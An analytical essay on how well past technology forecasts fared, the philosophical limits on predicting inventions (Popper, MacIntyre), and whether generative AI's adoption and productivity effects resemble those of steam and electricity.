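The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the clearest example of how much a forecaster's score depends on who judges it. His admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, based on counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. In an essay on well-known futurists, Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list that one such admirer had cited and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Karnofsky describes two further assessments, both of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, while false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

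Paul Crabtree found that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*. A similar doubt applies to this figure, because a long prediction that mixes several claims will usually contain something true.

Judges can disagree even when they use the same rules. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, used language models to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles by Arb's method. Ten of Arb's 14 predictions matched ones the models extracted, and the two scores agreed for seven of those ten. The automated scores were generally harsher. One article is a tiny sample, but if scores can differ on three predictions in ten, a gap of a few percentage points between two forecasters doesn't show which was more accurate.

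Much of the disagreement about accuracy comes from how forecasts are worded. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) contrasts forecasts that can be checked with forecasts too vague to check. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was slightly too high, since the actual figure was about 370. A 1964 forecast said that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". To score it, a judge would have to decide how many services count as "many" and whether a program that only plays chess has a "high IQ". Most forecasts of social effects resemble the second example, because they concern things that, unlike carbon dioxide, nobody measures, such as the strength of grassroots politics.

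A high score may also come from easy questions. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100% and attributes it to very conservative predictions and to taking the other side of bad bets. Someone who always bets against dramatic change can be right nearly every time and still give no warning when an important one is coming.

Finally, people tend to remember brilliant or ridiculous predictions, which distorts any collection made from memory. Albright avoided this problem by scoring a complete list, and Arb by searching whatever nonfiction it could obtain. But these predictions all came from books and essays that a publisher had chosen to print. Readers today can't check the expectations of weavers, shopkeepers and others who wrote nothing down.

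### Extrapolating trends

If steady trends explain the good results for computers, it makes sense to forecast from the trend directly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well this works for costs, using historical data on 53 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data from before some past date and comparing it with what happened next. Repeating this for many dates shows how large the errors usually are.

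Their model is a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Each technology's cost falls at its own average percentage rate, and each year also brings a random shock, which permanently raises or lowers the path. Shocks in neighbouring years may be related. If they are not, the error in the logarithm of cost has this variance:

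s² × (T + T²/m)

Here s is the typical size of a yearly shock, T is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, T, comes from future shocks. The second comes from errors in the estimated trend, which add up over every year of the forecast. With 20 years of data, the two terms are equally important in a 20-year forecast.

Suppose that a technology's cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 20 years, with yearly shocks of about 10%. The forecasts are then as follows:

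| Years ahead | Central forecast (today's cost = 100) | Range that should contain about two thirds of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 47 to 78 |
| 10 | 37 | 25 to 54 |
| 20 | 14 | 7 to 25 |

After 20 years the top of the forecast range is more than three times the bottom, but the forecast is still useful because a buyer can be fairly sure that the technology will cost much less than it does now. Farmer and Lafond found that, after adjusting for how much each technology's cost fluctuated, forecast errors for many technologies and periods followed the same distribution. Forecasters can therefore estimate how large their errors are likely to be, which Kahn and Wiener did badly and most of the others did not attempt.

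Another method, Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 comparison of the two methods, found that they usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is expected when production grows at a steady rate, because total production then doubles at regular intervals. A forecast's accuracy depends less on which method is used than on whether the trend continues.

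These tests probably make extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. A technology has a long cost record only if people kept making it, so failures are likely to be under-represented. Someone who extrapolates from the first few promising years of a new device cannot be sure that people will keep making it.

The method also depends on measuring the trend accurately. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. Luu points out that the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from countries that were catching up by reducing early deaths, so it does not show that the longest lives were getting longer.

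Luu makes a related criticism of Kurzweil's forecasts about computers. Kurzweil extended a curve, but chip engineers understood what produced it and already expected that making transistors smaller would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. A trend is safer to extend when the forecaster knows what drives it and can see that the cause will last.

### Methods with some record of success

Luu found that the relatively accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth and learned from their mistakes. His examples include the leaders of Microsoft in its early decades and the software engineer Steve Yegge, whose predictions he scores at 50%. The futurists with poor records tended to apply one big idea to everything. Luu chose his good forecasters from memory after the independent list included none, so he may have selected people who were lucky. Wise, who did not select people for success,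 found almost no benefit from expertise.

The telephone case suggests a way to reconcile the two findings. Experts may do no better than anyone else when they speculate in a magazine about life in fifty years, but much better when they have to decide what to build and customers soon show them whether they were right. Most of Pool's and Luu's best forecasters were in the second position. Quick feedback alone does not ensure accuracy, however. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page scores 69 of the report's own one-year AI forecasts at 57%, with half credit for partial successes. The forecasts were more accurate about technology and its builders than about dealmakers and governments.

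The most trustworthy forecasts extrapolate a quantity that has been measured for many years and include the likely error. Forecasts that a particular kind of machine would exist have also been fairly accurate in fields with such trends. They were much less reliable for vehicles, medicine and weapons, and at predicting the exact year a machine would arrive.

No method has a comparable record for social effects. Forecasters can use a falling price to estimate roughly when most families will be able to afford a machine, but not what they will stop doing once they own it. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes studying such questions with experiments in which researchers simulate a technology that does not yet exist and record how people behave when they use it. Few behavioural scientists have tried this. Researchers can observe how a volunteer reacts to a new device over an afternoon,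 but simulating a town where everyone has owned one for ten years is much harder.

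## Are some inventions and their effects impossible to predict in principle?

Better data and methods might have improved many failed forecasts. But the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that there is a part of the future no method could predict, because it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. They were right that such a part exists, but it is smaller than they believed and does not include the aeroplane or the suburb.

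### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against the belief that history follows laws which reveal where society is heading. He called this belief historicism, and Marxism was his best-known example. The blog ayjay reprints his argument, which has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
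2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can support predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism fails, because such predictions were its aim.

The first step in Popper's argument, that the growth of knowledge influences history, is hard to deny. Surgeons began wearing masks within months of learning that speech sprays bacteria, and Popper pointed out that even people who see ideas as by-products of material conditions must accept that ideas have effects.

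The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. If knowledge really grows, Popper wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who knew it today would make it today's knowledge. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?* by naimisha_forest, Popper accepted that this was not a logical proof but said he had one, which he published in 1982. The proof was meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. For example, a computer trying to predict what it will conclude next week would have to do next week's calculation today, so it would reach the conclusion today.

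Someone else might still predict those results. Soviet mathematicians in the 1980s already knew much of what Persi Diaconis would learn from them in 1990. Popper also applied the argument to whole societies, where it is therefore stronger. If everyone who might make the prediction belongs to the society, there is no outsider who could know its discoveries in advance.

Popper wrote that he had ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. Economists could still predict that certain things would happen under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he considered such if-then statements the normal form of scientific prediction. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system, unlike a society, is isolated and repeats its movements. Popper also warned against confusing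 trends with laws, since a trend can end when the conditions behind it change.

### MacIntyre's wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre used an example of Popper's to illustrate the second step. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first speaker struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes with dismay that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept makes no sense, since the prediction would have to contain the concept.

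People have predicted some inventions, such as flying machines. MacIntyre replied that a flying machine is not radically new because it merely combines two familiar concepts, a bird and a machine. He also said he was concerned only with predictions that people have good reasons to make, which excludes the lucky guesses of novelists like Jules Verne.

These replies make the argument easier to defend but much narrower, and they don't clearly separate radical innovations from combinations of familiar things. The wheel may itself be such a combination, since people in the Old Stone Age had presumably seen logs and round stones roll. If a critic can decide afterwards which concepts were radical, he can call any invention a combination if someone predicted it and radical if no one did.

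The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke suggested a better test in a chapter of his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). He imagined showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. He thought all four could understand how a car, a steam turbine or a helicopter worked once they got over the quality of the workmanship. A television, a computer or a nuclear reactor would baffle them however clever they were, because they had no concept of an electron beam or of splitting an atom. The test is rough, but it does not depend on whether anyone predicted the machine. The four would easily have understood a phonograph, so something other than the lack of a radically new concept kept people from building it sooner.

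MacIntyre based a separate argument on the logician Alonzo Church's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no computer program could pick out even some of the open questions that mathematicians will settle within ten years. This does not follow, because Church's theorem rules out only a method that works for every formula, not methods that work for some or well-informed guesses about the rest. For example, nobody has tested most 500-digit numbers to see whether they are prime, but a computer can test one within minutes. A program could therefore list thousands of untested numbers and correctly predict that each question will be answered as soon as someone runs the test.

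MacIntyre did not claim to have a strict proof. He wrote that he could not make sense of the suggestion that some genius might one day make the unpredictable predictable. He also thought computers able to simulate human behaviour would be no better than people at predicting radically new concepts, even if every movement in their circuits had a known cause.

### What people can foresee without the concept

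Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now, but this does not show that there will be any such knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions whose answers they do not know. This does not follow, because a student might know every answer.

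The objection is correct, and it changes the kind of claim Popper can make. People have learned from experience, not from logic, that they will go on making important discoveries. This is still a very safe bet, and the article would accept it too. So the practical conclusion still holds, but as a well-supported expectation.

A more damaging reply to MacIntyre is that people can know what a device will do without knowing how it will work. In the thirteenth century the English friar Roger Bacon wrote of large ships that one man could steer faster than a full crew could row, carriages that moved without animals, machines for walking on the seabed, and a flying machine whose seated passenger beat the air with artificial wings. Machines now do all four things, though aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Clarke regarded the passage as an act of faith, so MacIntyre could have dismissed it along with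 Verne. But by the 1890s people had good reasons to expect powered flight, because gliders flew and engines were becoming lighter. The astronomer Simon Newcomb had access to the same facts but argued that powered flight was impossible. Clarke called this a failure of nerve, which he distinguished from a failure of imagination.

Describing a device may not be enough to invent it, either. MacIntyre's Stone Age prophet would still have had no wheel after describing one. The Roots of Progress describes early wheels from Armenia that carpenters made by joining planks, with a hub much thicker than the rest. A simpler wheel, sliced from a log, would probably have split as it dried. Having the concept also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Craftsmen in ancient Central America made small wheeled animal figures, but nobody there made full-sized wheels, according to Scientific American's *Why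 It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* (2012). A common explanation is that they had no oxen or horses to pull a cart.

How much of an invention can be supplied just by describing it varies a great deal. In 1600, a description of the phonograph would have supplied most of what was missing, but someone who predicted that a light engine would drive a fixed-wing aircraft would still have been centuries of work away from one. MacIntyre's argument therefore best fits simple devices for which the main thing missing was the idea, even when the idea needed no new science.

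Nuclear energy shows how a missing concept can limit foresight. Long before 1939, some people expected engineers to release the energy in atoms. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made fun of them. Clarke writes that even the believers almost certainly pictured elaborate electrical machines, and that no scientist could have predicted a bomb made by banging two lumps of metal together. Clarke overstated this slightly. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough piece could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element would do it, and chemists in Berlin did not find the first signs that uranium splits until late 1938. In 1900 nobody could have described a chain reaction even that vaguely, because nobody knew about neutrons.

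| What a forecaster tries to foresee | Does Popper and MacIntyre's argument rule it out? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What a future machine will do | No | Bacon's carriage without animals |
| What a machine will cost | No | The falling price of computing |
| That somebody will solve a known problem | No | Powered flight, as seen from 1890 |
| A new combination of familiar things | No, but the description may amount to the invention | The phonograph |
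| A radically new concept | Yes | Nuclear fission, as seen from 1900 |
| An effect that nobody can describe without that concept | Yes | Treaties to limit uranium enrichment, as seen from 1900 |

"No" in the table means only that prediction is logically possible. A cost forecast can still be badly wrong, especially if it depends on a discovery that no one ever makes.

The same limit applies to people who say that something will never happen. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte said that astronomers could never learn what the stars were made of. Within about 25 years, chemists had shown that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in a spectrum, and astronomers could read those patterns in starlight. Comte could not have known about this method, so he had no basis for saying that astronomers would never find one.

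Some critics thought MacIntyre was denying that any social science was possible. Morrison (1972) rejected an earlier version of his position on those grounds in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*. MacIntyre is more moderate in *After Virtue*, where he lists several things about society that people predict well, including daily routines and statistical regularities such as the rise in colds every winter.

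### The present with one thing changed

People failed to foresee many things that required no new concept. Clarke said the car was easy to imagine because anyone could picture a carriage without a horse, according to The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*. He said it was hard to imagine the consequences of everyone having one, such as vast car parks and drive-through services. Yet a person in 1890 knew what a field full of waiting carriages looked like, and would have immediately understood a description of a car park.

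One limit on prediction is psychological, because people tend to imagine the future as the present with one thing changed. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, quotes a forecast of a personal helicopter that would burn anything from stove oil to aviation fuel. The forecast sounded reasonable in the 1950s, and as a boy in the 1960s Turchin was sure that people would soon have their own flying vehicles. People can easily picture a helicopter replacing the family car in an otherwise ordinary street, but they find it harder to keep in mind the noise, the cost of training millions of pilots and the traffic control that the street would then need. Ogburn made a similar mistake in 1946 when he imagined families saving up for aeroplanes as they had for cars.

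People have a good reason to imagine the future by changing one feature of daily life at a time. If each of ten features may change or stay the same, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible futures, and with twenty features there are over a million. Changing one feature at a time leaves only ten or twenty futures, few enough to think through, but it misses every effect that needs two or more changes together. For example, cinema musicians lost their jobs because of recording, amplification and film combined.

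People can work against this habit, unlike the lack of a concept, and sometimes they do. In 1937 a committee advising the American government listed 13 inventions that might soon have large social effects, as Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) reported. The mechanical cotton picker was first on the list, and the committee thought it might displace millions of field workers in the South. By the late 1960s machines picked nearly all American cotton. Inventors had already demonstrated such a machine, and the committee needed only one step of reasoning to predict its effect on jobs. It would have needed several more to predict where the workers would go and how their arrival would change the cities of the North.

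### How a background belief hid human extinction

Sometimes people fail to see a possibility because something they take for granted excludes it. For example, the intellectual historian Tom Moynihan, who wrote a 2020 book on how people discovered that humanity could die out, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities* that until the eighteenth century almost nobody could conceive of nature ending the human species for good.

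Moynihan thinks religion is part of the reason people did not conceive of extinction. Believers expected an apocalypse in which God would complete the moral order by sorting the good from the bad, and existence would continue in another form. They did not imagine a universe carrying on without anyone in it. But some ancient writers explained the world without divine purposes, and they did not conceive of extinction either. The Roman poet Lucretius thought the world was ageing and would one day fall apart, but he wrote that there could be no last member of any kind, and that other worlds must have their own peoples and animals.

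Moynihan attributes this to the principle of plenitude, the belief that whatever can happen will happen or, in a stronger form, will happen again and again. On this view, something is possible only if it sometimes happens, so given endless time, whatever is possible must keep recurring. Human beings exist now, so they are possible, and if they vanished they would eventually return. Aristotle also argued that if a species could disappear for ever, it would already have done so in an infinite past, yet the world is full of species. He considered that people of his own day might be living before the Trojan War, since the war too would happen again.

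Late medieval theologians helped to undermine this reasoning. They disliked the idea that God could not have made the world otherwise, so they defined the possible as whatever involves no contradiction. By that definition, something can be possible and never happen, or happen only once. Geologists later found evidence that the Earth had existed for a long time without complex life, which meant that its past was not an endless repetition. Astronomers suspected that the gap between Mars and Jupiter held the remains of a ruined planet. The idea disturbed the English writer William Godwin, who had believed that God left no region of matter unpopulated. In 1826 his daughter, Mary Shelley, published *The Last Man*, which Moynihan considers the first novel about human extinction in the modern sense.

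The evidence is mostly quotations from European philosophers, poets and naturalists. It shows that many educated writers reasoned from plenitude, but other people may not have. A farmer in a plague year, for example, may have wondered whether everyone would die. Moynihan compares the written record to fossils, which preserve only a few of the animals that lived and probably never the first of a kind. His explanation is still convincing for the writers he quotes, because several of them state their belief in plenitude outright and draw conclusions from it.

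Aristotle could have understood the sentence "all people will die and none will come back", but he would have had an argument that it was false. Telling him to be more imaginative would not have helped, because he needed a reason to doubt his definition of possibility. His case therefore does not fit neatly under either a missing concept or a habit of imagination. Ricardo was in a similar position when he reasoned from the limits of land.

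### When the outcome depends on everyone else

Even a forecaster who had every relevant concept and made no false assumptions would struggle to predict a technology's indirect effects, because they depend on how millions of people respond to it and to one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how sensitive such outcomes can be. He used the example of a riot, but the same reasoning applies equally well to telephones.

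In a hypothetical town of 100 households, one will buy a telephone whatever the others do. Another will buy once one household has a telephone, another once two have them, and so on up to a household that waits for 99. The first purchase triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and eventually every household has a telephone. If the household that was waiting for one neighbour waits for two instead, only the first household buys one. This change raises the average number of neighbours that households wait for from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference that no survey would detect, but it reduces the number of telephones from 100 to one.

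Adoption in real towns is less fragile than this, because people also respond to prices and advertising, and a telephone company can give the second household a discount. The example still shows why knowing what people want on average may not be enough to predict the outcome.

MacIntyre described further difficulties of this kind. The future depends on many decisions that people have not yet made. People also try to guess what others will do, while companies, unions and governments often have reasons to hide their intentions. Small accidents can matter too. He observed that a reasonably good player can win a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg for the Confederates, who lost the real battle. The player knows which troops will arrive, how long the opening stages will last and where the fighting will stop, whereas the Confederate general, Robert E. Lee, did not even know that he was about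 to fight the Battle of Gettysburg. Someone trying in 1878 to predict how the phonograph would affect musicians likewise did not know which later events would matter.

This causal limit is a matter of degree. A forecaster can often predict a general effect, such as more families living far from a railway station once most own cars, without knowing which towns will spread or what people will build there. People can also watch responses as they begin, although by then the technology may be hard to change. But some responses are inventions, as when musicians learned from records and created new styles. A forecaster who follows a chain of effects far enough will reach an idea that nobody has had yet.

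### Which limit explains which failure

The lack of a concept fully explains why people failed to imagine machines like the nuclear reactor, but not other kinds of machine. It doesn't explain why 74 Americans failed to mention the aeroplane in 1892, because Bacon had described a flying machine six centuries earlier. They may have believed that such a machine could not work, or they may not have thought of it.

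People fail to foresee an invention's direct uses mostly for psychological reasons. Nobody needed new physics to imagine a sewing machine, but people thought of sewing as handwork. Edison ranked music too low among the phonograph's uses partly because he pictured the machine in the offices he already knew. Missing concepts prevent people from foreseeing a direct use mainly when that use depends on a later discovery.

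The causal limit accounts for most of the difficulty of predicting indirect effects. Forecasters add to the difficulty by imagining only one change at a time, a habit they can do something about. A forecaster in 1900 could have asked what would happen to shops, schools and land prices if every family had a car, and might well have arrived at something like a suburb, but could not have known how many people would choose to live there.

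## Does AI so far follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies?

Generative AI produces text, images, computer code and other material in response to instructions. It reached the general public in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its indirect effects have had only about four years to appear. But economists can already check whether it has the three properties of a general-purpose technology and whether it has begun to raise productivity. Baily and colleagues judged in 2025 that it had all three properties. They reached the same conclusion in their 2026 update, but warned that the size and timing of any productivity gain remain very uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues agree that generative AI has the three properties but find little effect on national productivity so far.

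### How many firms and workers use AI?

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau, which samples American firms of all sizes, found that about 17% used AI in March 2026, according to Baily and colleagues. By December the figure was about 25%, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey found 88% in November 2025, but its sample is not representative and includes many large corporations.

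*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of all the firms used AI, as did 78% of those in the United States. The Census Bureau's figure for the same winter was 18%. Part of the difference probably comes from how the survey asked about AI use. Executives saw a list that included text generation, visual content, robotics and data processing with machine learning, and a firm counted as a user if it ticked any of them.

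Surveys agree more closely on how much people use AI, which is not very much. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026 and 16% used it daily, up from 50% and 13% at the end of 2025. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI played a part in 5.7% of American work hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. AI therefore passes the test of pervasiveness if we count the kinds of work it has reached, but it is still used for only a small share of that work.

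### Improvement and complementary innovation

The evidence for improvement is the strongest of the three. In 2007 a $349 graphics processor, the kind of chip that now runs most AI, could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second. In 2024 a $299 one could do 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of computing fell almost sixtyfold in those 17 years, or by more than 20% a year. The price of electricity fell by 10% a year when it was falling fastest, from 1912 to 1920. Better methods also halved the cost of training a comparable AI model about every eight months through 2024. Baily and colleagues rely on costs because a model can score higher without any gain in efficiency if its developer spends more on it.

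ChatGPT was an invention built on an existing technology. Before it, people mostly used OpenAI's models by writing programs or through a website for developers. ChatGPT let everyone else use them through a simple conversation window. Software companies have since added AI assistants to office programs and built coding agents that can find, change and test code with little supervision. Other firms sell agents that handle medical appointments and insurance claims, and robot makers use AI models to help machines map their surroundings.

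These are complementary innovations, but most are new software. The electric motor brought its largest gains when owners redesigned the factory around it, and The Economist found little sign in early 2026 that firms were reorganising around AI in a similar way. Baily and colleagues also treat this as an open question, citing the economist Timothy Bresnahan's observation that earlier kinds of AI spread mainly in firms that had been digital from the start and so had little to reorganise. In this respect, AI in 2026 looks like the electric motor in the 1890s, when most owners had at most replaced the steam engine with a motor.

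### Is AI spreading faster than steam and electricity did?

Nobody seems to have counted what share of firms used steam engines or electric motors in their early years. The nearest comparison is the share of work that each technology did or helped with:

| Technology and measure | Start | About 5% | About a quarter | About half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam: share of British steam and water power | 1712, Newcomen's engine | By 1760 (48 years) | Soon after 1800 (about 90 years) | 1830 (118 years) |
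| Electric motors: share of American factory power | 1885, Sprague's motor | About 1900 (15 years) | 1909 (24 years) | 1919 (34 years) |
| Generative AI: share of American work hours in which people use it | 2022, ChatGPT | By 2025 (under 3 years) | Not by mid-2025 | Not by mid-2025 |

By this measure, AI reached its first 5% about five times as fast as the electric motor did, probably mainly because its users already owned computers and phones with internet connections. A factory owner in 1890 had to buy motors, wire the building and often generate his own power.

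The table's measure of use and its starting date both favor AI. A motor that supplied 5% of a factory's power did 5% of the physical work, but a person who uses AI during an hour may still do most of that hour's work alone. A timeline from the San Francisco Fed (2026) dates data-driven machine learning, the approach behind today's models, to the 1990s. If the count starts then, AI has already had about as long as the electric motor needed to power half of American factories. Steam also looks quicker if the count starts with Watt's first commercial engines in 1776, because it then took 54 years to supply half of British power.

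### Has the payoff begun?

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist and co-author of the 2018 paper on the productivity J-curve, wrote in the Financial Times that AI's benefits to productivity were finally visible. He calculated that American labour productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing, so each worker must have produced more. Brynjolfsson concluded that the country was passing from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", but said that only several more periods of strong growth could confirm this.

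The official figures were lower. When Brynjolfsson wrote, forecasters expected output to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, but the first official estimate was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. Productivity grew 2.1% in 2025, according to the revised official figures reported in *Productivity Increased in Q4*, from the trade paper Used Car News, or 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The exchange company CME Group gives the official figures for the two previous years.

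| Period | Growth in American labour productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Average since 1947 | 2.2 |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.1 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Productivity has clearly grown faster than in the 2010s, but only at about its average rate since 1947, and it grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024. The latest figure is also uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated it at 2.1% in November 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised it to 2.4% a month later (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). That 0.3-point revision is about as large as some estimates of AI's total contribution to annual productivity growth.

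Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, adapted Solow's remark about computers and wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Slok said that AI might or might not be on a J-curve.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publish a stricter measure, a version of total factor productivity that also removes the effects of better-qualified workers and the business cycle (The Overshoot). *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) reports that this measure grew by just 0.2% over a year.

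The two measures also give different odds that a period of fast growth has begun. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth. The model put the chance that the United States was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 at 57% based on labour productivity, but 21% based on total factor productivity. The bank's economists see reason for cautious optimism because the same gap opened in 1996, early in the computer boom. This is a weak reason, because one earlier boom cannot show how often such a gap closes without a boom.

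### What else could raise productivity?

The first alternative explanation is the investment boom, which is an effect of building AI rather than using it. If equipment per worker grows by 3% a year and capital has a weight of 0.4 in growth accounting, labour productivity grows by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2% a year with no gain in efficiency. American companies have been spending enormous sums on data centres and their chips. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that this and related spending accounted for about 90% of economic growth in the first half of 2025. Growth would not have been 90% lower without it, since some of the money and labour would have gone elsewhere.

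Changes in the workforce can also raise average output per hour. Suppose that 90 workers each produce $100 of output an hour and 10 workers each produce $40. The average is $94. If one of the less productive workers leaves the country, the average for the other 99 is $94.55, which is 0.6% higher although no one produces more. The Economist argues that tighter immigration policy had this effect in 2025 by removing workers from farming and construction, and that a sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect.

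The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the faster growth. Syverson, another co-author of the J-curve paper, wrote in 2026 that growth picked up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT appeared and while investment in AI was still small. The pickup coincided better with a burst of new businesses and job changes that began during the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues also think it mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. Neither point rules out that AI has begun to contribute since then.

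If AI had caused productivity to accelerate, the acceleration should have been greatest in the industries that use AI most. Syverson compared industries and found a positive relationship, but it was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception was retail, where productivity accelerated a great deal although few retailers used AI. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, but Syverson acknowledges that leaving out the industry that fits worst is a poor way to test a theory.

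The information sector, which includes software and publishing, is the most promising case. It uses AI heavily, and the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) found that its productivity had grown much faster than usual, and much faster than the whole economy's, since generative AI arrived. But technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and cutting surplus staff also raises output per worker. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics thinks overhiring explains the earlier cuts but not the later ones, which continued while the industry boomed.

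The Economist estimated AI's contribution directly, from how much people use it and how much time it saves. The share of work hours that involved generative AI rose by 5.7 − 4.1 = 1.6 percentage points, and studies of real workplaces find average gains of 15–30%. The extra use should therefore have added between

1.6 × 0.15 = 0.24 and 1.6 × 0.30 = 0.48 percentage points

to productivity. The magazine considers even this too generous, because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use and that nobody has to correct the results.

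Furman's estimate is lower still. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese news service Yicai, quotes him as saying that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. American labour productivity grew by about 14% over that period. But Furman is optimistic, and expects annual growth of about 2.5% in future.

### What firms can report

National figures combine AI's effects with everything else in the economy, so several groups of researchers have asked companies about AI directly. In the four-country survey, 89% of executives said that AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. The average gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. Executives expected a further gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.3%. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that American employees expected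 only 0.9%.

The survey is a good source on what executives have noticed. Central banks recruited most of the respondents and did not pay them, and the executives' past forecasts of their own sales had been fairly accurate. But few managers could separate a 1% gain due to AI from normal changes in sales. The answers also came in broad bands, and Yotzov and his co-authors counted any gain under 5% as 2.5% and any larger one as 7.5%, so the average of 0.29% is approximate. A firm still spending staff time on learning to use AI would also have reported no gain, whether or not a gain came later.

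*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports another American survey, of nearly 750 corporate executives. They credited AI with an average productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. The 2025 figure is about 18 times the yearly gain in the four-country survey. Both surveys rely on executives' impressions, and such a large difference suggests that neither average is precise.

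In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, and the share was flat. Profit is a poor measure of productivity, because a company can work more efficiently without earning more if its competitors do the same and prices fall, or if it pays the savings to its AI supplier. Still, the figure suggests that wider use of AI has not yet brought more companies a gain they can see in their accounts.

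Researchers can also measure productivity from company accounts instead of asking managers for their opinions. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence evidence from Italian firms* (2026) combines a survey on AI use with balance sheets and employment records. It compares productivity changes in firms that adopted AI with those in firms that did not, and finds that adopters became more productive and more profitable. This method can detect gains too small for a manager to notice. But only about 10% of Italian firms used AI in 2024, mostly the larger and more knowledge-intensive ones, and these firms might have outperformed the others even without AI.

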